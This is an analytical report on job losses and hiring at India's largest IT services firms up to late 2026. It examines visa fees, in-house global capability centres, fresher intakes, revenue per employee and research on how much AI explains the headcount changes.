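Indian firms use H-1B visas to send employees to work near American clients. The United States issues 65,000 of these visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees.

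In September 2025 President Donald Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026) reported that an appeals court refused to revive it in July. The Department of Homeland Security then proposed a similar fee of $103,265 through the ordinary rule-making process, with public comments open until 24 September.

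Trump has nevertheless renewed the original order until 21 September 2027. The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports that he also signed an order for closer scrutiny of employers, particularly those accused of laying off Americans while using H-1B workers. Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026) notes that the courts had blocked the fee he renewed. In autumn 2026, employers therefore faced a fee that was formally in place but still in litigation, and a proposed second fee that would replace it.

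On 8 October the US Labor Department also suspended eight employers from its permanent labour certification programme, the first step towards a green card for many foreign employees. Business Standard's *US suspends 8 IT firms from permanent labour certification programme* (2026) lists them as Infosys, Tata, Wipro, HCL, Cognizant, Capgemini, Microsoft and Adobe. Mullick's *US PERM suspension delays Green Card path for Indian tech workers* (2026) says the suspension does not affect H-1B visas. Free Press Journal's *H-1B To Green Card Transitions Remain Limited* reports that TCS said it had filed fewer than ten applications in two years, and that Nasscom said few H-1B employees moved to permanent residency this way.

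A fee of $100,000 is about twice TCS's annual revenue per employee, so a firm would rarely pay it for an ordinary engineer. The fee would add little to the total costs of a company that sends few people to the US. If TCS had paid it for all of the roughly 500 employees who travelled on H-1B visas in the first half of FY26, it would have spent $50 million, less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue.

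If the firm gives the job to an American recruit or an engineer in Bengaluru, its headcount stays the same. It falls only if the firm uses a subcontractor or loses the contract, so visa policy is unlikely to explain a loss of tens of thousands of employees.

### Work and staff lost to GCCs

A company that buys IT services can instead open a GCC in India and employ the engineers itself. The insurer in the earlier example could save up to $900,000 a year, which was its supplier's profit before AI, and keep the knowledge of its systems in-house. But it would have to rent offices, recruit staff and pay them even when there was no work. Unlike a small company, a large bank can spread these costs over thousands of employees.

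More companies are deciding to open their own centres. KPMG puts the number of GCCs in India at 1,800, more than 500 of them focused on AI and advanced analytics, while Brickwork puts it at "more than 1,700". Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov estimated that the centres employed over 1.9 million people in FY24, more than the six IT firms combined. Private equity firms are now encouraging the companies they own to open centres too, according to the brokerage Equirus Securities, cited in ANI's *AI Fuels India Tech Growth; Cloud Spend to Reach $17.5B* (2026).

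GCCs take both contracts and employees from the IT firms. When a client moves a 100-person contract to its own centre, the supplier needs 100 fewer people, even though the amount of work in India has not changed. A firm such as TCS or Infosys can replace an engineer hired by a GCC, but perhaps at a higher salary. In Xpheno's 2025 data, nearly half of the senior employees who left had gone to GCCs.

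Export figures suggest that much of the industry's growth is going to employers other than the largest firms. India's technology exports rose by $31 billion in FY26. ICRA's average of $50,000 in revenue per employee implies combined revenue of roughly $77 billion for the five largest firms, so the 2 to 3 per cent growth that ICRA expected that year would have added only about $2 billion. GCCs probably account for much of the rest, because India counts their services to foreign parent companies as exports. The comparison is rough, since the IT firms also earn revenue through their foreign subsidiaries.

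Some of the IT firms now sell services to the centres. Business Today's *How India’s IT giants are reinventing themselves for the AI era* (2026) describes TCS and HCLTech as expanding into "GCC-as-a-service", in which the supplier helps a client set up and run its centre. This brings in revenue but also makes it easier for clients to leave. Under one common arrangement, the supplier builds the centre, runs it for a few years and then transfers it to the client along with its staff, who leave the supplier's headcount that day.

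### Employment across the whole industry

Nasscom estimates that India's technology industry added about 135,000 jobs in FY26, bringing the total to about 5.9 million. The five largest firms lost about 7,000 people in the same year, so other employers must have added roughly 142,000. Those employers include GCCs, foreign IT companies such as Accenture and Cognizant, and faster-growing Indian firms such as Persistent and Coforge.

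The growth rate of 2.3 per cent matches the one CIEL HR gave for permanent technology jobs, and the two may come from the same data. Nasscom has an interest in showing that the industry it represents creates jobs, but its total is broadly consistent with KPMG's figure of 5.8 million for FY25, up from 4.1 million in FY19.

The industry is still growing more slowly than before. It added an average of more than 280,000 jobs a year between FY19 and FY25, about twice the number for FY26. An engineer who leaves one of the six firms has more employers to choose from than the firms' headcounts suggest, but fewer new jobs are opening each year than before.

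## Which workers lose jobs and which are hired

The workers losing jobs seem to be mainly experienced people in routine technical work, while the firms still hire tens of thousands of graduates a year and compete for specialists. The firms publish how many graduates they hire, but information about who is losing jobs comes largely from what recruiters have told reporters.

### Experienced staff in routine work

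Neeti Sharma, chief executive of the staffing firm TeamLease Digital, told Business Standard in October 2026 that companies were laying off more people than they hired as replacements, particularly among workers with five to twelve years' experience. She named application maintenance, manual testing, infrastructure support and first- and second-level (L1/L2) support services as the affected areas. A typical case would be an engineer in their early thirties who joined from college and now leads a small team testing a bank's software by hand.

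Sharma gave no numbers for these groups, and the article includes no dataset. Her firm recruits for IT companies, so she probably hears about many vacancies and meets many people who have lost their jobs, but those people may not be typical of the six firms' staff. She also said there was still no net addition of staff, although the same article reported growth at the five largest firms.

TeamLease Digital counted close to 40,000 layoffs across India's technology industry in about a year, many of them among mid-level managers, according to The Star's *The end of ‘easy’ IT jobs?* (2026). That is plausible, since Oracle alone dismissed an estimated 10,000 to 12,000 people in India. But the count covers far more employers than the six firms and is not broken down by task.

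Two analysts who spoke to the news site Moneycontrol about the 2025 cuts at TCS also described falling demand for mid-level staff in manual testing, infrastructure support and project coordination, People Matters reported. TCS's cuts seem to have affected older workers than those Sharma describes. Das and Shinde (2025), in *Costly middle layer faces the axe amid IT sector layoff drill*, reported that the company planned to cut mainly senior grades, including employees in their late forties and fifties.

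Age data from Infosys do not suggest a general loss of mid-career staff there. People aged 30 and under made up 50.7 per cent of its workforce in March 2026, down from 53 per cent a year earlier and at least two-thirds until FY18, according to an analysis by the newspaper Mint, reported by Outlook Business. Total headcount rose from about 324,000 to 328,000 over the year, so the younger group shrank by about 5,000 while the older group grew by about 9,000. Some of that change comes from employees turning 31. Employees with five to twelve years' experience can be on either side of 30, so testers with eight years' experience could still have left in large numbers.

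Sushovon Nayak, an analyst at the brokerage Anand Rathi, told Mint that companies were focusing more on employees aged 30 to 40, who know the clients and can learn new skills. A survey of 200 Indian companies by the consultancy EY and the business association CII found that mid-level and specialist roles were expanding while entry-level hiring had fallen by 20 to 25 per cent, SightsIn Plus reported.

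These findings can be consistent with Sharma's account if firms decide whom to dismiss and hire based more on people's tasks than on their years of experience. For example, a firm may dismiss a manual tester with eight years' experience and hire a cloud engineer who also has eight years' experience.

The FY22 hiring boom may also help explain why engineers with five to twelve years' experience are under pressure now. TeamLease Digital estimates that the whole sector hired 600,000 new graduates in FY22 and only about 250,000 the year after, as reported in Outlook Business' *TCS Layoffs Signal Collapse of IT Sector’s Traditional Talent Pyramid*. Those who joined in FY22 reach five years' experience in FY27, so an unusually large number of engineers are entering this group just as routine work needs fewer people.

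### How many graduates the firms hire

The table shows the number of freshers at the four firms with available figures. A dash means the number was missing from the reports used here.

| Company | FY25 | FY26 | April to September 2026 | Plan for FY27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 42,000 | 44,000 | about 24,000 | 25,000, possibly about 40,000 |
| Infosys | – | over 20,000 | 8,000 to just over 10,000 | 20,000 |
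| HCLTech | over 7,800 | – | 7,192 | – |
| Wipro | – | 7,500 | about 1,000 | at least 7,500 |

The FY25 figures come from Analytics India Magazine. TCS's *Best in Class Talent Management* gives the company's FY26 intake, and People Matters reported the Infosys figure for that year.

TCS's hiring plan is uncertain because 25,000 may be only its first batch of offers. Its chief executive, K. Krithivasan, said in April that the company had made 25,000 offers "to start with" and planned more, according to Rediff's *TCS Makes 25,000 Fresher Offers* (2026). Sudeep Kunnumal, the human resources chief, said the company was still on track to hire around 40,000 a year, TelecomTalk reported. But in October, Business Standard gave 25,000 as the expected total. About 24,000 graduates had already joined by the end of September, so TCS would have to almost stop hiring them for six months to finish at 25,000.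 That would be its smallest intake since FY20, when it made 30,000 offers. The peak was 78,000 in FY22.

Wipro often hires late in the year. It planned to hire 10,000 freshers in FY26 but lowered its target to between 7,500 and 8,000, according to Business Today (2026). It hired 7,500, more than 3,000 of them between January and March, and declined to set a target for FY27 because demand was too volatile, People Matters reported. By October it was aiming to at least match the previous year's total, which would mean hiring about 6,500 people in six months.

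Tech Mahindra said it would hire fewer freshers in FY26 because it was moving existing staff to new work.

### How graduates can join while experienced staff leave

A firm can hire many graduates and still lose experienced staff, because it does not have to replace leavers at the same grade. The table follows the hypothetical firm with 1,000 employees through a year of 13 per cent attrition. The firm fills some senior vacancies by promotion and hires only freshers from outside.

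| | Juniors | Mid-level | Seniors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of year | 600 | 300 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Resignations | −80 | −40 | −10 | −130 |
| Promotions (net) | −20 | +15 | +5 | 0 |
| Freshers hired | +140 | 0 | 0 | +140 |
| End of year | 640 | 275 | 95 | 1,010 |

Headcount rises by 1 per cent, but the firm has 30 fewer mid-level and senior employees. At the salaries used earlier, its annual wage bill falls from $10.4 million to about $10 million. It has not dismissed anyone, but an experienced engineer looking for a job there would find no vacancies.

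The firms also hire experienced people, but at least 40,000 freshers joined four of them between April and September 2026, about two and a half times the net increase in staff at all five. UnearthInsight's estimate that freshers made up 60 to 65 per cent of that increase therefore understates how much the firms depended on graduates.

Freshers have low salaries, but they do not earn the firm money immediately. Infosys's chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, described the company's graduate hiring as an investment in future capacity, and Business Today noted that utilisation including trainees had fallen. *It's no country for freshers as IT firms revisit campus hiring playbook* (2026), a news article republished by HFS Research, reports that companies say graduates need longer training before clients will pay for them. A large intake may therefore reflect the work a firm expects next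 year more than the work it has now.

### Demand for specialists

Sharma told Business Standard that jobs in AI, cloud computing, cybersecurity and specialised engineering were growing by around 16 per cent a year, while overall IT hiring had fallen by 3 per cent. If these specialists made up a fifth of hiring a year earlier, hiring for other roles must have fallen by nearly 8 per cent, or by about 11 per cent if they made up 30 per cent.

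Much of this growth may be outside the six firms. In April Sharma said that hiring in AI, data and cybersecurity was growing by 18 to 27 per cent a year at GCCs but by only 4 to 6 per cent at IT services companies, according to The Week's *Structural reset from AI gains reducing need for execution-heavy workforce* (2026). She put the shortage of qualified people at 25 to 60 per cent and salary growth at 10 to 12 per cent.

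The large firms also fill some specialist roles without adding employees. Krithivasan said a permanent recruit in India took three to four months to join, so TCS used subcontractors when a client needed someone quickly. A recruiter who works with IT firms told Rediff that TCS was hiring more highly skilled freshers on Rs 800,000 to Rs 1.2 million a year, but that many campuses did not produce people with these skills. TCS reported hiring just over 750 specialists with consulting expertise in FY26, compared with more than 44,000 freshers.

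Forecasts of total demand are much less certain. NITI Aayog, an Indian government think tank, estimated in October 2025 that automation could displace up to two million technology jobs by 2031. It also estimated that the sector could instead gain around four million jobs within five years if India trained enough people. Because the range is so wide, the estimate is more useful as an argument for training than as a prediction.

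### What job openings can show

Xpheno publishes a monthly count of technology job openings in India. The table combines figures from Shinde's *AI Skills Drive IT Hiring Surge* (2026), People Matters' *Tech hiring remains weak; 27% drop in job openings reported* and Outlook Business.

| Month | Openings in IT services | All technology openings |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | about 80,000 | – |
| October 2025 | 42,000 | – |
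| March 2026 | – | 119,000 |
| June 2026 | – | 93,000 |
| September 2026 | 57,000 | 117,000 |

IT services companies had about a third more openings in September 2026 than in October 2025, but far fewer than in February 2025. The wider total also includes software companies, start-ups, GCCs, the Big Four accounting firms and technology jobs in other industries.

Nearly 60 per cent of the openings in September were for mid-senior and senior staff. Openings for people with up to two years' experience fell to 10,000 in June, down 44 per cent from the previous year. In October 2025, "mid-junior" jobs had the steepest annual fall, at 28 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for entry-level jobs. Some of the mid-junior jobs would probably suit people near the lower end of Sharma's five-to-twelve-year bracket.

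However, a firm's headcount can move in the opposite direction from the industry's job openings. TCS added 9,279 employees between April and June 2026, although the industry's openings fell to a 28-month low in June. The company hired 14,000 campus graduates that quarter, more than the number of entry-level openings across the industry in June. Graduates usually accept campus offers months before they start, so a count of current vacancies can miss them. Wipro's headcount then fell by 6,716 between July and September, while openings were recovering.

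Most openings may just replace people who leave. At current attrition rates, about 17,000 people resign from the six firms each month. The 57,000 openings in September include those at other IT services companies, yet they equal little more than three months of resignations at the six firms. An employer may also leave a vacancy unfilled or give it to an employee who is between projects.

Advertisements that mention AI are an even weaker guide to new jobs. The job site Indeed found that software development roles mentioning AI grew by 138 per cent between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026. An employer that adds "experience with AI coding tools" to an ordinary advertisement for a Java programmer raises this figure without creating a job. The percentage also depends on the starting point. If 5 per cent of advertisements mentioned AI in 2024 and the total number stayed the same, about 12 per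 cent would mention it in 2026.

### What happens to people who leave

There appear to be no published figures on how many former employees of the six firms find work, how long they search or what they then earn. The closest is Xpheno's 2025 data on senior staff who left. More than nine in ten of them had moved to GCCs or other IT services companies, and the rest had joined other multinationals or Indian firms.

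That breakdown may be too optimistic. Every person in it has a new employer, so Xpheno probably left out people who were unemployed or had retired. Das and Shinde noted that it was unclear how many of the departures were layoffs. People who resign to take a better job usually have no gap in employment, so their experience is a poor guide to what happens to people who are dismissed. Xpheno also collected the data before most of the dismissals at TCS.

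The evidence on time out of work is anecdotal. Outlook India's *Slow Death of IT Sector Jobs* (2026) describes a 52-year-old whom Oracle dismissed after 14 years. In early June he was still looking for a job, having applied to at least five companies a day since April. Oracle is not one of the six firms, and one person's search cannot show how long others take to find work.

Pay after re-employment is equally hard to judge. Rising salaries for AI specialists help people who already have AI skills, but a manual tester may have to accept a more junior job or a lower salary to enter a new field. According to Xpheno's analysis, reported by People Matters, changing conditions in the United States may also lead more technology workers to return to India, which would increase competition for the same vacancies.

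### Retraining

The firms' main reply is that employees can learn the new skills. Infosys's chief executive, Salil Parekh, said that people who "continuously reskill" and graduates who already know how to use AI would benefit most, as People Matters reported. TCS has published the most detailed figures:

- Employees completed 69 million hours of learning in FY26, according to Zee Business' *TCS Headcount*. That is about 118 hours each, or around 15 working days.
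- By March 2026 more than 270,000 employees had what TCS calls higher proficiency in AI and machine learning.
- Three months later the number was over 312,000, or 53 per cent of the workforce, according to Outlook Business' *TCS Adds 9,279 Employees In Q1*.

The retraining programme is large, but its figures cover only training, not what happened to workers afterwards. A useful measure would be the number of maintenance or testing staff who moved to AI or cloud projects and were still there a year later. Earlier retraining at TCS did not prevent the 2025 dismissals.

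Training seems much less common outside the largest companies. Sharma said fewer than 25 per cent of workers in India received formal training, and companies gave laid-off workers limited help with reskilling. Some workers pay for their own training. The Star interviewed a 39-year-old Indian woman in Dublin whose employer, an American financial software firm, had not renewed her contract. She spent about 200,000 rupees, or $2,152, on a 12-week online AI course. She was still in her old job when interviewed, so her case does not show whether the course helped her find another.

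### Engineering graduates and the supply of experienced staff

India produces about 1.3 million engineering graduates a year. TCS, Infosys and Wipro hired around 71,500 freshers in FY26, equal to about 5.5 per cent of that total. Even a large cut at these three firms would directly affect only a small share of graduates, but other employers have also become more cautious. In November 2025, at least five university placement heads expected both IT services companies and multinationals' technology centres to hire fewer students from the class of 2026, according to *Engineering colleges begin to stare at uncertain hiring* (Bagai and Bardia, 2025).

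A graduate with a job offer may still have to wait to start work. Business Today reported in March 2026 that nearly 1,000 people were waiting for joining letters from Tech Mahindra, and that more than 200 Wipro recruits had reported delays earlier in the year. One Wipro recruit created OnboardWatch, a website where candidates anonymously report delayed or withdrawn offers. People with a problem are more likely to post there, so the site's reports can't be used to estimate how common delays are. A delay can cost a graduate months of income without affecting the company's reported headcount.

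CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reports that experts worry hiring fewer graduates could lead to a shortage of experienced workers. Juniors have traditionally learned by writing simple code, testing it and fixing faults. AI now does more of this work, but the firms still need people who can recognise when its output is wrong. Kashyap Kompella, founder of the advisory firm RPA2AI Research, expects developers to spend less time writing code and more time checking, integrating and securing it. It is unclear how new graduates will learn to do this well if they do little of the simpler work first.

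Smaller intakes today mean fewer experienced engineers later. As a rough estimate, if 13 per cent of the remaining recruits leave each year, about 38 per cent of an intake is left after seven years. At that rate, TCS's 78,000 recruits from FY22 would become about 29,000 engineers with seven years' experience, and the 44,000 from FY26 about 17,000. An intake of 25,000 would leave fewer than 10,000.

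TCS could recruit experienced people from other companies, but this would not solve a shortage if those companies had also cut their graduate intake. The large FY22 graduate intake should delay any shortage until the early 2030s. By then the firms may also need fewer experienced engineers, if AI can do more of the checking.

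## How much of the loss AI explains

AI's role in the loss depends on how many more people the six firms would employ if AI tools had not improved since late 2022. That number could be large even at a growing firm, because one that added 5,000 people might otherwise have added 20,000. It could also be close to zero at a shrinking firm that lost work for another reason.

Estimating how much of the loss is due to AI requires comparing actual headcount with what it would have been if nobody's tools had improved. If TCS alone had gone without AI, rivals would have underbid it, and it would probably employ fewer people than it does now.

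### Why companies credit or deny AI

A company or recruiter that names AI as the cause of job losses has not estimated what would have happened without AI. A manager may honestly blame AI for leaving a tester's job vacant, even if a client's budget cut would have led to the same decision. Xpheno's count, as Mathrubhumi reported it, has the same problem because it does not compare the six firms with similar employers that used AI less.

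A firm can make a shrinking workforce look like progress by crediting AI. Investors may forgive slow growth if they think a firm is becoming more efficient. TCS's chief executive, K. Krithivasan, told analysts that the company aspired to be the world's largest AI-led technology services company, according to Kashish. A firm that has lost contracts to a rival also has a reason to blame AI or the economy.

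Companies also have reasons to deny AI's role in job losses: clients who hear that AI has replaced staff will ask for lower prices, and employees who fear for their jobs may leave. TCS had both reasons to deny that AI caused its 2025 dismissals, but its denial could still be true.

### Splitting headcount growth in two

Headcount equals revenue divided by revenue per employee, so for small changes:

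headcount growth ≈ revenue growth − growth in revenue per employee

If revenue grows by 3 per cent and revenue per employee by 2 per cent, a firm needs about 1 per cent more people. The table applies this calculation to the large firms, using constant-currency revenue. It leaves out LTM, which has only about 5 per cent of the six firms' staff.

| Firm and period | Revenue growth | Headcount growth | Growth in revenue per employee |
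|---|---|---|---|
| TCS, FY26 | −2.4% | −3.9% | +1.5% |
| Infosys, FY26 | +3.1% | +1.6% | +1.5% |
| TCS, year to Sept 2026 | +2.8% | +0.8% | +2.0% |
| Infosys, year to Sept 2026 | +1.5% | +0.2% | +1.3% |
| HCLTech, year to Sept 2026 | +2.6% | +1.6% | +1.0% |
| Wipro, year to Sept 2026 | +0.6% | +0.4% | +0.2% |
| Tech Mahindra, year to Sept 2026 | +7.2% | −2.6% | about +10% |

The FY26 revenue figures come from Quartr's *Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) Q4 25/26 earnings summary* (2026) and Infosys' *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*. The headcounts come from Zee Business' *TCS Q4FY26 Results* and Baroda eTrade. The lower rows compare July to September 2026 with the same quarter of 2025.

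Revenue per employee rose 1.5 per cent at both TCS and Infosys in FY26, although TCS lost 23,460 people and Infosys gained about 5,000. The difference in their headcount growth therefore matches the difference in their revenue growth.

The calculation for the five firms together can go back to FY23. ICRA's *IT Services* reports that the dollar revenue of its sample of Indian IT companies grew 3.6 per cent in FY25, and forecasts growth of 2 to 3 per cent for FY26. The table uses an assumed growth rate of zero for FY24 because ICRA's earlier data show that revenue was shrinking slightly by late 2023.

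| Year | Revenue growth in dollars | Headcount growth | Growth in revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY24 | about 0% (assumed) | −4.3% | about +4.5% |
| FY25 | +3.6% | +0.8% | +2.7% |
| FY26 | +2% to +3% (forecast) | −0.5% | +2.5% to +3.5% |

The FY26 range is probably too high. TCS's growth that year was 1.9 percentage points higher in dollars than in constant currency, because revenue in euros and pounds converted into more dollars.

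One-year figures depend heavily on the months compared. TCS's revenue in the June 2026 quarter was 2.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Wright Research. Headcount had fallen by 3.1 per cent since June 2025, so revenue per employee was up 6 per cent. Three months later, the annual increase in revenue per employee was only 2 per cent, mainly because the large fall in staff in July to September 2025 had dropped out of the comparison.

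### Other reasons for higher revenue per employee

The weaker rupee can make a small gain look large, as TCS's FY26 results show.

| TCS, FY26 | Revenue growth | Growth in revenue per employee |
|---|---|---|
| In rupees | +4.6% | +8.8% |
| In dollars | −0.5% | +3.5% |
| In constant currency | −2.4% | +1.5% |

Higher utilisation also raises revenue per employee. India Business & Trade's *The productivity gap* reports that nearly half of the growth in Infosys's revenue per billable employee in FY24 came from higher utilisation. But Infosys's utilisation, excluding trainees, fell from 84.1 to 83.0 per cent between the last two quarters of FY26, according to Informist. On its own, that fall would reduce revenue per employee by 1.3 per cent, almost as much as it rose over the whole year.

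Reselling other companies' software, like subcontracting, adds revenue without adding employees. India Business & Trade lists it among the reasons revenue per employee rose. If a firm with $1 billion in revenue resells an extra $30 million of licences, its revenue per employee rises by 3 per cent with almost no extra work.

Acquisitions also change the mix of work. domain-b's *AI's Productivity Gains Yet to Materially Lift IT Sector Performance* estimates that Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro spent about $1 billion on seven deals in the first nine months of FY26, mostly for cloud, engineering and consulting skills. Consultants usually charge more per hour than maintenance staff.

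AI can raise revenue per employee without reducing how many people a firm needs. Infosys's chief financial officer, Jayesh Sanghrajka, said most of its FY26 growth came from pricing because volumes were weaker, and he attributed the growth partly to better prices for AI work. Dias (2026), in *Infosys Q4 Growth At 4.1%, Margins Steady At 20.9%*, describes volumes as largely flat. In this industry, volume usually means the amount of work billed, so Infosys seems to have charged more for about the same number of hours.

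### How price cuts hide AI's effect

The split between revenue and revenue per employee can also understate AI's role, because AI reduces revenue too. In the earlier example of the insurer's maintenance contract, AI cut the staff needed by 17 per cent, and a client that took the whole saving paid 13 per cent less. Revenue per employee rose by only 4 per cent. Someone who saw only the supplier's accounts would attribute about four-fifths of the job losses to falling revenue, although AI had caused all of them.

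A better estimate starts with the price cuts. HCLTech expects AI to reduce revenue from its existing mix of services by 2 to 3 per cent a year. In the insurer's contract, the number of staff needed fell by 1.25 per cent for every 1 per cent cut in price. If both figures held at all five large firms, the firms would need 2.5 to 3.75 per cent fewer people each year for existing work, or about 39,000 to 58,000.

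New AI work offsets some of the job losses on existing work. TCS's AI revenue grew from an annual rate of about $2.3 billion in January to March 2026 to $3.1 billion in July to September. If each person on this work brought in 50 per cent more revenue than the company average, the extra $800 million would support about 10,000 people. If TCS had lost jobs on existing work at HCLTech's rate, it would have lost 7,500 to 11,000 over the same six months.

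The two effects would roughly cancel out if clients had bought all of the AI work in addition to their other projects. But some of it probably replaced other projects, since TCS's non-AI revenue was falling. The net loss at TCS over those six months could therefore be anywhere from about zero to 11,000 jobs. These figures are based on one company's forecast and a hypothetical contract, so they show only a plausible scale.

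The estimate also shows that AI could have had a large effect even though headcount rose in 2026. The five firms could have added 6,000 people over the year while AI removed 30,000 jobs that they would otherwise have kept or created.

### Whether the timing fits

The five firms' headcount fell most in FY24, before coding agents could complete long tasks, and grew in the first half of FY27, while those agents were improving rapidly.

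Revenue per employee does not follow the spread of AI either. It grew fastest in FY24, when firms were shedding surplus staff from the hiring boom. India Business & Trade reports that at some firms it had only returned to its FY19 level, and domain-b finds it broadly flat since 2020. Much of the rise since FY23 may therefore be a recovery from overhiring.

However, contracts may delay AI's effect. A five-year contract signed in 2022 comes up for renewal in 2027, so many clients may not yet have had their best chance to demand a lower price. If so, the largest cuts in labour are still to come and would not appear in data up to FY26.

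The headcount growth in early FY27 is weak evidence against this, because it came largely from hiring graduates for future work. Experts quoted in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026) cautioned that the growth did not necessarily mean steady demand had returned.

### Comparing employers that use the same tools

The large firms can all buy much the same AI tools, but their revenue per employee has changed by very different amounts. telecomlive's *IT firms see AI-led rise in productivity metric* reports UnearthInsight's figures, in dollars, for FY24 to FY26. Revenue per employee rose by 10.7 per cent at HCLTech and 4.8 per cent at Infosys, was roughly flat at Tech Mahindra and fell by 6.3 per cent at Wipro. At TCS it rose from $48,342 to $51,353, an increase of 6.2 per cent (the article incorrectly gives 6.8 per cent).

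Wipro's fall may partly reflect how the figure was calculated. The TCS figure matches a full year's revenue divided by the number of staff at the end of the year. If UnearthInsight used the same method for Wipro, it would have counted everyone who joined through an acquisition in the second half, but only the revenue they brought in after joining.

HCLTech is a useful case because it is open about AI's effects. Its chief executive, C. Vijayakumar, put the gap between revenue and headcount growth at 1 to 1.5 percentage points in one quarter of FY26. A restructuring programme reduced the company's operating margin by 1.2 percentage points in the last quarter of that year, but six months later its headcount was at a record high.

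Two foreign-based rivals complicate the picture further:

- **Accenture** grew by 7 per cent in constant currency in the second quarter of 2025, while revenue fell at TCS and Wipro, according to Forrester (2025). The tools were available to all three, so AI alone does not explain why TCS and Wipro had less work.
- **Cognizant** may cut 12,000 to 15,000 jobs, most of them in India, under a programme called Project Leap, as reported by Gupta (2026), in *IT layoffs*. This is about the size of the programme TCS announced in 2025.

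Cognizant does similar work to the six firms, and Forrester reported that it expected growth of 4 to 6 per cent in the rest of 2025. Weak sales are therefore unlikely to explain its cuts, unless its business worsened in 2026. AI may be part of the reason, but a company can also restructure to raise its profit margin, as Tech Mahindra has done.

Business Today's *Tech layoffs in India in 2026* (2026) reports that over 18,000 technology jobs in India are at risk, including jobs at Cognizant. That figure covers only job cuts, not hiring by other companies.

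GCCs are the most informative comparison, because they employ people with similar skills in the same cities. There is no direct measure of how AI has affected their staffing, but figures for the whole industry offer some indirect evidence. Revenue rose by 6.1 per cent in FY26 and headcount by 2.3 per cent, according to Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026). Revenue per employee therefore rose by 3.7 per cent, slightly more than at the five largest firms. The wider industry still added 135,000 people, because its revenue grew faster than theirs.

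Nasscom's later data suggest an even larger difference. Business Standard reported in February 2026 that Nasscom expected exports to grow by 5.6 per cent, to $246 billion. In November, Nasscom published a figure of $264.4 billion, an increase of 13.3 per cent.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A global capability centre's revenue is usually what its parent company pays to cover its costs, so it rises with salaries even if nobody produces more. AI may also be helping these centres take work from the IT firms, by making it easier for clients to do the work in-house. In that case, AI would reduce jobs at the six firms without reducing them across India.

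### What studies have found

The largest recent survey of Indian IT employers found that most believed AI had reduced their hiring. Mishra, Kedia and colleagues (2026) conducted the survey, reported in *AI and Jobs*, for the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in New Delhi. They surveyed 651 people at about 620 firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026.

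| Question | Decrease | No major change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI on overall hiring | 65% | 11% | 24% |
| Entry-level staff, past 24 months | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| Mid-level staff, past 24 months | 25% | 33% | 42% |
| Senior staff, past 24 months | 4% or 14% | 82% | 14% or 4% |
| Expected effect of AI on workforce, next two years | 27% | 44% | 28% |

The order of the labels in the survey's chart points to 14 per cent reporting fewer senior staff and 4 per cent reporting more.

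These answers show the direction of change but not its size, because Mishra and colleagues did not ask how many jobs were involved. They also counted each response equally, although 17 per cent came from firms with fewer than 100 employees and only 14 per cent from firms with more than 10,000. About one in ten people approached took part. OpenAI supported the study and helped develop the idea, which is a reason for caution about its conclusion that AI has not caused large-scale job losses.

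Demand rose most for the occupations that respondents considered most exposed to AI, including software developers. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that AI complements skilled technical work. They acknowledge that companies may instead use AI most where demand is already growing fastest.

*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a preprint, tests whether hiring slowed more after 2022 at Indian IT firms with greater exposure to AI. It covers 13 listed firms from FY10 to FY25 and scores each firm's exposure by its lines of business.

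Annual net hiring fell from 8.3 to 3.1 per cent at high-exposure firms and held near 7.7 per cent at low-exposure engineering firms. After adjusting for fixed differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with headcount growth only about 0.4 percentage points lower per year, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. With only the better-quality data, the effect was 3.9 points and statistically significant.

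For a firm of 600,000 people, the two estimates amount to about 2,400 and 23,000 jobs a year. Neither is very reliable, because the data cover only 13 firms. The engineering companies also serve different clients, so demand for their work may have held up for reasons unrelated to AI. The data also end before the most capable coding agents came into use.

AI could reduce other hiring even before ChatGPT, according to Stapleton's *AI and Services Led Growth*, which analysed Indian online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. It found that a 1 per cent rise in the growth of an employer's AI vacancies reduced growth in its other vacancies by 3.6 percentage points. However, the study covered earlier machine-learning systems and measured advertisements rather than hires.

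### Evidence from young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. There was no comparable gap for experienced workers.

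In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the employment gap for young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more people leaving. The gap remained when they excluded technology firms but shrank when they accounted for education. They describe the results as patterns, not proof that AI was the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed in their response to the paper's 2025 version, which had found a 16 per cent decline.

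The result may not apply to the six Indian firms. An AI tool at an assumed $100 a month costs 30 per cent of a junior's $4,000 annual salary in India, but only 1.5 per cent of an $80,000 salary in the United States, so replacing an Indian junior saves far less. Indian firms also need a supply of graduates to keep the staffing pyramid cheap. At least four of them hired heavily on campuses in 2026, while recruiters reported the worst losses among experienced staff in routine work.

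### Three explanations

Phil Fersht, chief executive of HFS Research, sees AI as the main force. He told a newspaper, in a report reposted by Visit in Rajasthan, that AI was "fundamentally changing delivery economics" rather than replacing jobs overnight. In his view, clients now expect more work for less money, so firms stop hiring well before AI can do a whole job. This explanation fits the price cuts at renewal and HCLTech's growth without extra staff, but it does not easily explain why the largest fall came in FY24 or why GCCs kept hiring people with similar skills.

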